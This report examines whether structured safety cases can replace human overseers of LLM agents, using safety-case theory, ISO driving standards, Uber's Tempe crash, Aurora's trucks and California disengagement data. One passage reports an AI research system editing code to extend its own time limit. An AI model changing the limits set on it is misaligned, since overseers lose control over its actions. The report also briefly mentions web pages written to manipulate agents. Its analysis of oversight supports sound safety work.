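# Replacing human oversight of AI agents with argued safety cases

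## What a safety case is and what a human overseer does

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, warplanes and driverless cars, mostly so that a regulator or a board of directors can decide whether the system may run. A safety case might also justify removing the person who oversees an LLM agent. An LLM agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Many agents stop and ask for a person's approval before they do anything serious. This is slow, and the person often clicks "yes" without reading the request.

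In an invented example, a company lets an agent free up disk space on one of its servers every night. One night the agent is about to delete 400 files, and nobody will check the list first. Some weeks earlier, the company's engineers wrote a document arguing that deleting files without review is acceptable, and their manager signed it. Can such a document ever justify skipping the review, and what would it have to contain?

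### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, asks for a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The standard is acceptable safety because nobody can deliver absolute safety, and the context matters because almost anything, even a house brick (Kelly's example), is dangerous if misused. Kelly warns that a company can have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. In the safety cases Kelly had reviewed, engineers often supplied hundreds of pages of analysis but almost no argument for why it showed the system to be safe.

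*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) sets out the standard terms for the parts of a safety case. A *claim* asserts a property of the system, such as "the train is safe". *Evidence* is a test result, record or other artefact that establishes a fact bearing on a claim. An *argument* is the rule that links evidence and smaller claims to a bigger claim. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or that its evidence supports it.

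For the agent that deletes files, the engineers' case might have one main claim and three smaller ones under it.

- **Main claim:** the agent can delete files on this server at night without a person's approval, and the company will permanently lose a file it needs no more than once in ten years.
- **The folder claim:** the agent can delete only inside one folder of temporary files. The evidence is the permission settings on the agent's account, plus a test in which engineers told the agent to delete files elsewhere and the operating system refused every attempt.
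- **The restore claim:** for thirty days, the company can bring back anything the agent deletes from that folder. The evidence is a set of nightly copies and the records of monthly drills in which staff restored files from them.
- **The discovery claim:** if the agent deletes a file that somebody needs, somebody will find out within thirty days. The evidence is an alarm that goes off when a program asks for a missing file, and a trial in which engineers removed files on purpose and waited for it.

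The engineers argue that if the three smaller claims hold, the agent may well delete the wrong file, but the company gets it back. The stated context is this server, this version of the agent and these settings. Kelly would also want the case to list its exclusions (he mentions sabotage) and give an expiry date. The engineers do not claim that the agent picks the right files. Swapping in a worse model would not weaken their argument, as long as that model could not get out of the folder either.

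Readers then look for flaws in the case. The first finds that an accounting program uses one of the files in the folder once a quarter. If the agent deletes that file in January, the alarm won't go off until the end of March, after the copies are gone. This is a *rebutting* defeater, a reason to think the discovery claim is false. A second reader points out that the restore drills used only small text files, while the folder also holds large databases. This is an *undercutting* defeater, because the restore claim may still be true but the drills don't show it. A third reader asks where "once in ten years" came from, since nobody has measured how often the alarm fails.

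*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how a case changes as its authors deal with such doubts. They may add claims, add evidence, or judge that a doubt does not apply. Here the engineers could move the accounting file to another folder and run a drill with a large database. The alarm's failure rate is harder to settle, and they might leave that doubt open. Under Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed, they may do that only if they say so. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a case is complete only after its authors have explicitly accepted any remaining defeaters.

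The same work describes a scoring rule from Goodenough and colleagues, who write confidence as *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters in the argument and *x* is the number resolved. The company's case scores 2|3, which is not a probability of two-thirds, because the rule doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the open one may matter more than the other two together. A worse problem is that *y* counts only the defeaters somebody thought of, and people who have spent months building a system are badly placed to think of them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, therefore requires an active search for defeaters to guard against confirmation bias.

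Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case a little differently, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They add that reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. They also insist that the main claim be about an outcome. "We tested the agent with the best available methods" describes what the engineers did, and someone still has to explain why that means the company will keep its files.

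### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases developed in response to industrial accidents. Under the older approach, an operator showed that a plant was safe by following the regulator's rules on how to build it. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, begins the history with the Windscale nuclear accident of the late 1950s, and Risktec's *Regulatory reform* reports that the concept was already present in the British nuclear industry under an Act of 1965. After the disasters at Flixborough in England (1974) and Seveso in Italy (1976), European legislators extended it to other major hazards. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people; the operator kept pumping gas after it knew of the fire, according to NCC Group (2026), a consultancy. Lord Cullen's report on the disaster led to a rule requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case.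 The companies involved in these accidents had safety standards but, in Kelly's reading, had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically. The new regime moved responsibility for demonstrating this from the regulator to the companies. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) reports that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case before approval. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and autonomous vehicles also write them, and AI developers have begun to.

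Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. Most practitioners consider them effective, while critics say they give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Critics can point to examples such as the Nimrod military aircraft and the Cruise robotaxi, where people accepted safety arguments that proved wrong.

### The overseer's three jobs

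A human overseer approves an agent's actions beforehand, interrupts them as they happen, or reviews and takes responsibility for them afterwards. These are separate jobs that require different skills and information and go wrong in different ways.

**Approving** means looking at a proposed action and saying yes or no. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that people start rubber-stamping when there is a lot to approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use the term "approval fatigue" for the same problem among users of agents, who stop paying close attention to what they are approving after enough prompts. A person can also approve a whole range of actions at once by setting the task, limits and permissions before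 the agent starts, which Passi and Singh (2026) call "steering" in *The Oversight Fallacy*.

**Interrupting** means watching the agent work and stopping it when something goes wrong, with the human "on the loop". Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that the overseer of a high-risk AI system be able to override or reverse its output and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. (The Act applies only in part so far; the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline puts full effect in 2028.) For the systems it covers, a good safety case alone will therefore not remove the need for a human overseer. But Passi and Singh point out that a stop button does not help users who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. People also lose attention during long, uneventful watches. And some actions happen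 too fast to interrupt. A person watching the server at three in the morning would probably see 400 files disappear before they could reach the keyboard.

**Reviewing and answering** happen after the agent has acted. A reviewer reads the logs and looks for errors, perhaps across thousands of actions together, a role called "over the loop". This works for large volumes but finds harm to any one person late. Answering means explaining the loss to the people who suffered it, putting it right and perhaps losing a job over it. Passi and Singh worry that organisations hand this duty to users who had no real chance of preventing the failure, and they borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position.

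A safety case has to beat the oversight it would replace, which is more realistically a tired employee on the two-hundredth prompt of the night than an attentive expert who reads every proposed deletion. The company's folder and alarm may look like a poor substitute for the expert, but they look rather good compared with the tired employee. That comparison becomes more realistic as agents improve. Mitchell and colleagues cite what Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the less practice and awareness its operator has left when they need to step in. Passi and Singh likewise argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users grow complacent.

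None of these researchers concludes that human overseers should be removed. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around what overseers need, and employers to train and rotate overseers. Passi and Singh hold that human oversight will always be necessary because failure is an ordinary part of how agents work. Their evidence shows that having a person present proves little, but not that anything else would do better. Anyone who wants to remove the person has to supply that evidence separately.

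### What does the work at run time

"Replacing the overseer with a safety case" is shorthand, and it can mislead, because other measures replace the overseer. The safety case is the argument that those measures do the overseer's work well enough. If the agent goes wrong while deleting files, the permission settings keep it from deleting anything outside the folder, the alarm reports a missing file, and the company can restore its data from the nightly copies. The safety case is a document, so it can't block a deletion or bring a file back.

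One can therefore read any such case by taking the overseer's jobs one at a time and asking what now does each. Limits on use and automatic checks can take over approving, because they rule out some actions in advance. An automatic safe stop can take over interrupting. In-service monitoring, which means collecting and acting on safety data after a system has gone into use, can take over reviewing. In the invented case, nothing interrupts the agent. That is a legitimate choice if the engineers argue for it, and they argue that the company can undo every deletion, so nobody needs to stop one halfway. No mechanism can take over answering for the result. The manager who signed the document took that job on, or the company did, and a case that leaves this vague omits part of the overseer's role.

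The distinction also explains how a sound safety case can become unsound. Suppose a colleague gives the agent's account access to a second folder. The safety case reads as convincingly as before, but its claim about which folders the agent can access is now false. Only something that runs alongside the agent, or a person who checks the settings, will reveal this.

The field of driverless vehicles has the best-developed vocabulary for such measures, and this report uses two of its terms throughout. The first is the *operational design domain*, or ODD, which is the set of stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate. According to ISO (2022), the international standards body, these can be conditions of place, time or environment, and can include the state of the vehicle, such as its speed. A robotaxi's ODD might be certain streets of one city, below 45 miles per hour, without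 snow. Setting an ODD does part of the job of approving trips, because it rules out whole classes of them before they start.

The other term is *minimal risk condition*, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip safely. For example, a car reaches one when it pulls over and parks after ice has covered a sensor. In ISO's table of automation levels, a level 3 system drives, but a "fallback-ready user" must be able to take over. A level 4 system still operates inside a limited ODD, but it has to bring itself to the minimal risk condition without relying on a human. The ODD limit and the minimal risk condition depend on each other, because conditions can change faster than a vehicle can leave them. Koopman and Widen, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), argue that a vehicle also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen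 event suddenly puts it outside its ODD.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

An ODD defines where a vehicle may drive. It doesn't list what can happen there, and no list could be complete. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", addresses this problem by covering harm from systems in which nothing has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard on a highway. Every part works as built, but the system isn't good enough to interpret that sign correctly. Most of an LLM agent's mistakes are also of this kind.

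The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they make the system behave dangerously. The four groups are known-safe, known-unsafe, unknown-unsafe and unknown-safe. The road sign was in the unknown-unsafe group until somebody discovered it. Nobody can give a current example from that group, because naming a scenario makes it known. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how scenarios move between groups. Finding a hazard turns an unknown-unsafe scenario into a known-unsafe one, and fixing the hazard makes it known-safe.

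Testing therefore shrinks the unknown-unsafe group. Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle has 1,000 hidden hazards, each of which turns up once in 100,000 trips on average, independently of the others. At the start, about one trip in 100 meets a hazard. The testers drive 100,000 trips and fix every hazard they meet. The chance that a particular hazard never turned up is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37 percent, so about 368 hazards remain and about one trip in 270 still meets one. Another 100,000 trips reduce that to about one in 740. A total of a million trips would remove nearly all the hazards.

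But suppose there are another 1,000 hazards, each of which turns up once in ten million trips. The same million trips would leave about 905 in place. About one trip in 11,000 would still meet one, compared with one in 10,000 at the start. A run of 5,000 trips without trouble would then prove little, since it would happen more often than not with all 905 still there. A clean record puts a limit on how often the remaining hazards can occur in conditions like those of the test. It can't show that there are none, and it is little guide to how bad the next one will be.

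ISO 21448 accepts this. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) stresses that the size of a group in the standard represents the number of scenarios in it, and that risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it does. For unknown scenarios, the developer must use statistical testing to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets a criterion fixed beforehand. One possible target is a given number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found that the standard provides no method for measuring the unsafe set itself and instead suggests sixteen ways of evaluating the remaining risk.

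Since the estimate may be wrong, the 2022 edition added a clause on the period after release. The developer must define a monitoring process before the first customer drives the vehicle. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this process is partly meant to check the developer's estimate of remaining risk at release. A safety case on this model therefore remains open to revision after release.

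### LLM agents and open environments

An open environment, such as a road, is a setting whose possible situations nobody can list fully in advance. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) adds that the goals of autonomous systems are often open too. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in many unstated details, which an autonomous system has to fill in itself.

LLM agents are even more open-ended. Passi and Singh describe an agent as a language model joined to an "action layer". The user states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan with whatever tools, files and outside services the agent can reach. The model can misread the goal, and the plan can go wrong during execution. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this openness is by design. People want agents because they need no step-by-step instructions, and for the same reason nobody can list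 all their possible sequences of actions and failures. While a car can steer, brake, accelerate and signal, an agent with a command line can write and run new programs, so even its range of actions is open.

The agent may also be able to change the limits set for it. In 2024 Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research from first idea to written paper. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, instead of making the experiments faster as it should have. In the invented case, the folder claim holds only if the permission settings are stored somewhere the agent cannot write to.

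An agent's environment is also less stable than a car's. The arithmetic about hidden hazards assumed a fixed set that testers could work through. That is a fair first approximation for a road network, which changes slowly. But an agent that browses the web reads pages that anyone may have written that morning, perhaps with the agent in mind, and uses services whose owners update them without notice. New unknown-unsafe scenarios can therefore appear while testers are still removing the old ones.

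## People in the driver's seat at Uber and Aurora

Companies that test self-driving vehicles on public roads usually put a safety driver in the driver's seat, who must take over when the software makes a mistake. Taking over is a form of interrupting, one of the overseer's three jobs. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road while the car's safety driver was looking down. Uber's self-driving unit then began writing safety cases. Seven years later Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, used a safety case with the same outline to justify an empty driver's seat on a Texas highway, but it put a person back in the seat within three weeks.

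### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night, on a lit road that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. Its radar detected the woman from about 350 feet away, early enough for the car to stop.

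| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for, and where it expected her to go | The car and the safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | |
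| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Steering around it no longer possible; software holds back braking |
| 1 | | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | | Alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

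Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a new record, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. In both cases, it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for something it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

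Uber knew of this hazard, so it wasn't an unknown-unsafe scenario. The company's training course for safety drivers included motorised dummies that played pedestrians, and drivers told the investigators that they routinely met people crossing where they shouldn't. Uber relied on the safety drivers to handle the hazard.

It had done the same with emergency braking. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software held off braking for one second, in case the danger was a false alarm or the driver took over. It did not warn the driver when that second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

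The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real figures might have been worse. However, in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

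### A person as the main safeguard

All this left the safety driver as the main protection against a crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance a few months earlier. A camera facing her showed that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile.

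The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Uber's plan depended on drivers being attentive, but the company did little to check whether they were. It banned phones and had cameras in the cars, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's recordings.

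Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. This removed a second pair of eyes and a colleague whose presence would have made it awkward to watch television on the job.

The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The driver only partly fits the idea of a "moral crumple zone", since she broke a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death. But Uber had designed a system in which one distracted person was enough to cause a fatal crash, and it already had 18 reasons to expect distraction.

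### Why people are bad at watching

Researchers use the term *automation complacency* for the poor monitoring that sets in when a person supervises a machine that usually works. The NTSB cites studies that found it in simulated industrial monitoring (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) and in air traffic control (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001), along with cases from aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are less prone to it when the task is simple. They are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so they supervise a more reliable machine less well. The board concluded that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation for failures.

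An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that once in 5,000 laps, the software gets into trouble that only the driver can fix. A driver who has done 73 laps has had about one chance in 70 of meeting such a case. On nearly every lap, she could have looked at a phone without consequence. If engineers then make the software ten times better, that chance falls to about one in 700, while the temptation to look at the phone stays the same.

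An earlier alert on the same trip suggests that this driver could take over when warned. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and she had control of the car within three seconds. In the crash, the alarm came a fifth of a second before impact, so she had to notice the danger without its help. An overseer who responds to alarms is only as reliable as the alarms, and the software will not sound one for a danger it has failed to recognise.

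Uber first responded by monitoring its drivers more closely. When it resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, each car again carried two people. A new camera system chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and updated its own software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified. The board considered these changes a beginning. They strengthened human oversight but did not provide a case for ever removing it.

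### From Uber's framework to Aurora's

Uber published a safety report in November 2018, shortly before those tests resumed. *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a review on a safety engineering blog, welcomed the company's plan to write a safety case but found nothing in the documents that looked like a formal one. By June 2019, *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019), a set of slides from Uber's self-driving unit, listed five principles that the case would have to satisfy: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

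In July 2019 Uber published a framework, a template of claims for a safety case. Quartz reported that it started from a single claim, that Uber's self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and worked down to what engineers would have to develop and verify. Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety and a former federal safety official, told Quartz that companies could go on certifying themselves without "relying on the government to give a stamp of approval".

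Safety engineers had mixed views of Uber's framework. In the mailing list discussion *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Hunter (2019) was glad that Uber had made it public but noted that it lacked the strategy and context that should support the goals. Jackson (2019) was harsher, arguing in the same discussion that such a framework has little meaning unless it states explicitly which environments the car can cope with, since these will presumably be fewer than human drivers can handle. Kelly's insistence on context supports Jackson's point, because "public roads" covers both a quiet retirement village and Tempe at ten at night.

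A safety case might have helped prevent the crash. To justify testing with one person in the car, it would have had to claim that this person reliably notices hazards and reacts within a few seconds. A reviewer who watched even a small sample of Uber's recordings would probably have rejected that claim. But a careless author could have supported it by citing only the phone ban and the three-week training course.

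The approach reappeared at Aurora, where Beuse had become vice president of safety, according to My TechDecisions. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework development and tailoring* (2021) kept the five principles, and its top-level claim has the same wording as Uber's. The first three of the five claims under it are that the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation, when parts of it fail, and in the face of foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The fourth is that the company evaluates and resolves every identified safety issue that poses an unreasonable risk, and the fifth is that the company is trustworthy. The fourth claim covers only identified issues, so the argument about unknown-unsafe scenarios has to come from elsewhere in the case.

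Aurora derives individual safety cases from this template. When Aurora published the framework in August 2021, Autonomous Vehicle International quoted Beuse as saying the company used it to review evidence and be confident about putting vehicles on the road "both with and without a vehicle operator". To run a truck without an operator, engineers have to argue that it is safe without relying on a person to take the wheel.

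Aurora says the full framework contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, but it has published only the top four levels of claims. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to structure such arguments, notes that the public version is for communicating with outsiders and includes no evidence for its claims. Outsiders can therefore see what Aurora would have to prove, but not whether it has. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* concedes that some risk always remains, but nevertheless describes the framework as "enabling partners and customers to know our technology is acceptably safe".

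### An empty seat for less than three weeks

On 1 May 2025 Aurora began regular driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston with Uber Freight and Hirschbach Motor Lines, as Trucking Dive reported. Aurora had committed not to deploy a product until it had a strong, evidence-based argument that the product was safe, so by launching it in effect declared that the argument for this service was complete. On some trips an observer rode in the back of the cab and could not steer from there.

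On 16 May Aurora's chief executive announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the observer was moving to the driver's seat. Urmson explained that PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for a person there "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", and Aurora agreed out of respect for a long-standing partner. He was confident that safety did not require this, citing the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the safety case and more than 6,000 driverless miles on the route.

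The observer's role is unclear. Urmson said the observer "will not operate the vehicle" and that the software would remain responsible for all driving, including pulling over to a safe place to reach the truck's minimal risk condition. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person would "be able to intervene if needed". Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts 'Observers' Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks* described the job as monitoring, as observers had done for years before the launch. These accounts are compatible if the observer has working controls but is told not to expect to use them. After Tempe, that arrangement is worrying, because someone who is formally unnecessary has even less reason to stay alert than someone who is formally the last line of defence.

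### A gap in the argument or an unpersuaded partner?

Aurora's account is that its argument was sound and its partner PACCAR wanted more than the argument required. This is plausible, because the request concerned the truck rather than the driving system, and Urmson did not report any change to the software or the development plans. PACCAR also had a reputation to protect, since its truck would appear in photographs of any serious accident. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that the logo of Peterbilt, a PACCAR brand, was missing from the front of the first driverless truck. That would fit with PACCAR not wanting to be closely associated with the project, though there may be a more ordinary explanation.

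Yet Aurora's top-level claim is about vehicles, including their prototype parts, so the claim that the truck is acceptably safe when something fails has to cover those parts too. PACCAR presumably knew them better than anyone, so its request is at least a possible defeater for that claim. A large number of tests does not resolve it unless the tests covered those parts. The 6,000 miles do not resolve it either, because a part that fails on average once in 20,000 miles has about a three-in-four chance of getting through 6,000 miles without failing.

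An observer who was never to touch the controls could do nothing if such a part failed, so the request must have been about something else, such as liability or appearances. If the observer could brake or steer, the truck had a human safeguard again, and someone should have shown that it worked.

Aurora's public statements show that PACCAR, an outside party, was not persuaded. They don't show whether the safety case had a gap, because the evidence that would settle this is unpublished, and Insurance Journal, Axios and Trucking Dive all took PACCAR's reason from Urmson's post. The more serious weakness was that Aurora wrote the case, judged it and launched on the basis of it. Aurora put a person back in the seat after an objection from PACCAR, a supplier whose cooperation it needed. A supplier with less bargaining power might have had the same worry and failed to change anything.

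*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 miles and Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks with its system. In July Aurora introduced a second generation of trucks with a different manufacturer, International (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Roush, which produces them, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*). The new base vehicle may have removed the problem of PACCAR's parts. But the word "driverless" in these announcements doesn't establish that every driver's seat is empty, since Aurora also used it in May 2025 for trucks with an observer in that seat.

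Kodiak, a competitor, has kept its observer while it finishes its safety case. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, and that Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. Earlier that month, the company had described its safety case as 93 percent complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Like a count of resolved defeaters, that figure measures progress through a list and doesn't show whether the remaining 7 percent concerns paperwork or something as critical as the brakes.

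## California's disengagement reports and the rules that replaced them

Aurora wrote and judged its own safety case before launching in Texas. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at each step towards operating without a driver. For over a decade, companies testing there had to count how often a person took over from the software, and journalists and campaigners used the counts to rank the companies. In April 2026 the DMV dropped this requirement and began to demand safety cases.

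### What companies reported and what they left out

From 2014, every company with a testing permit had to report each year how many miles its cars had driven themselves on public roads, and each *disengagement*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take manual control at once. In a car with no driver, it was a switch-off required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. Each company used its own judgement to decide whether safety had required a takeover of its cars.

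The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Of these, 4.192 million were driverless, according to the California State Assembly paper. Companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in simulation or in other states, nor disengagements in commercial service, which runs under a separate deployment permit.

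The reports left out commercial service, which made up most of the driving. Companies drove 9.07 million test miles in the year to November 2023, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and 4.50 million the following year, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Adding the latest figure brings the three-year total to about 23 million. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and September 2025, by the Assembly's count. Even if Waymo had driven every test mile in the state, the reports would have covered little more than a third of its driving. By September 2026, it was giving about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

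Claims Journal (2020) noted that the companies questioned the value of the disengagement data. But the American public had no other standardised measure of the technology at the time.

### A league table the state warned against

The figures below come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, a press release in which an advocacy group analysed the last reports.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
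|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used the comparison to attack Uber's plan to deploy robotaxis with Nuro's technology. The California DMV had warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

Older figures support the warning. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported that in 2020 Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement and Cruise 28,520. Three years later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company lost its driverless permits, while Waymo's service kept growing. The two rates gave no sign of this difference, although a single terrible crash doesn't measure a fleet's safety either.

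Waymo's disengagement rate was about a third worse in 2025 than in 2020, although it had launched a large commercial service in between. A likelier explanation than worse software is that Waymo moved its easier miles into commercial service and kept safety drivers for new places and new software.

### How equal danger can produce unequal rates

Suppose two fleets run the same software on the same roads for a million test miles each. In each fleet, the software makes 20 mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody took over. Fleet A's managers tell their drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, while Fleet B's managers tell theirs to wait until the danger is obvious.

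| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that prevented a crash | 20 | 20 |
| Takeovers when the car would have coped | 480 | 30 |
| Total disengagements | 500 | 50 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Without drivers, both fleets would crash about once in 50,000 miles, but Fleet B's disengagement rate looks ten times better. Its test is also riskier, because its drivers leave themselves less time to take over. If a car crashes before its driver touches the wheel, Fleet B's disengagement total falls to 49 and its rate improves slightly. A company that wants a flattering figure therefore has a reason to discourage early takeovers, even though the Tempe crash showed the danger of taking over too late.

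Read strictly, the law doesn't require Fleet A to report most of its 480 unnecessary takeovers, because they weren't needed for safety. But a driver with half a second to decide can't know whether a takeover is necessary, and two companies may later classify the same takeover differently. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

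Testing on easy routes also lowers the disengagement rate. Suppose the software mishandles one in ten sets of roadworks. A car that meets roadworks every 200 miles in the city will need a takeover every 2,000 miles, while one that meets them every 2,000 miles in the suburbs will need a takeover every 20,000. The suburban car is in less danger per mile, but it would lose that advantage in the city. Readers therefore need to know the operational design domain (ODD) in which a company measured its disengagement rate to make much sense of it.

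Anyone who wants to empty the driver's seat needs the first row of the table, the number of takeovers that prevented a crash, and the companies did not have to report it. To estimate it, engineers have to work out what the car would have done if the driver had kept still. They can replay the moment in simulation, but the answer is only as good as their model of the car and of everyone around it. (Counts of how often people stop a software agent have the same gap.)

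### What the reports were good for

Companies also had to describe where and in what conditions each disengagement happened, and these descriptions are useful even if the rate isn't. If fifty drivers take over at temporary traffic lights, the software probably has a weakness there, even if none of the cars would have crashed.

*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* cites several studies that used the reports in this way. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) studied the triggers of disengagements, their trends, and the limits of the regulation. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) examined the "who, what, when, where, and why" of disengagements. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) worked on software to extract causes and effects from the reports.

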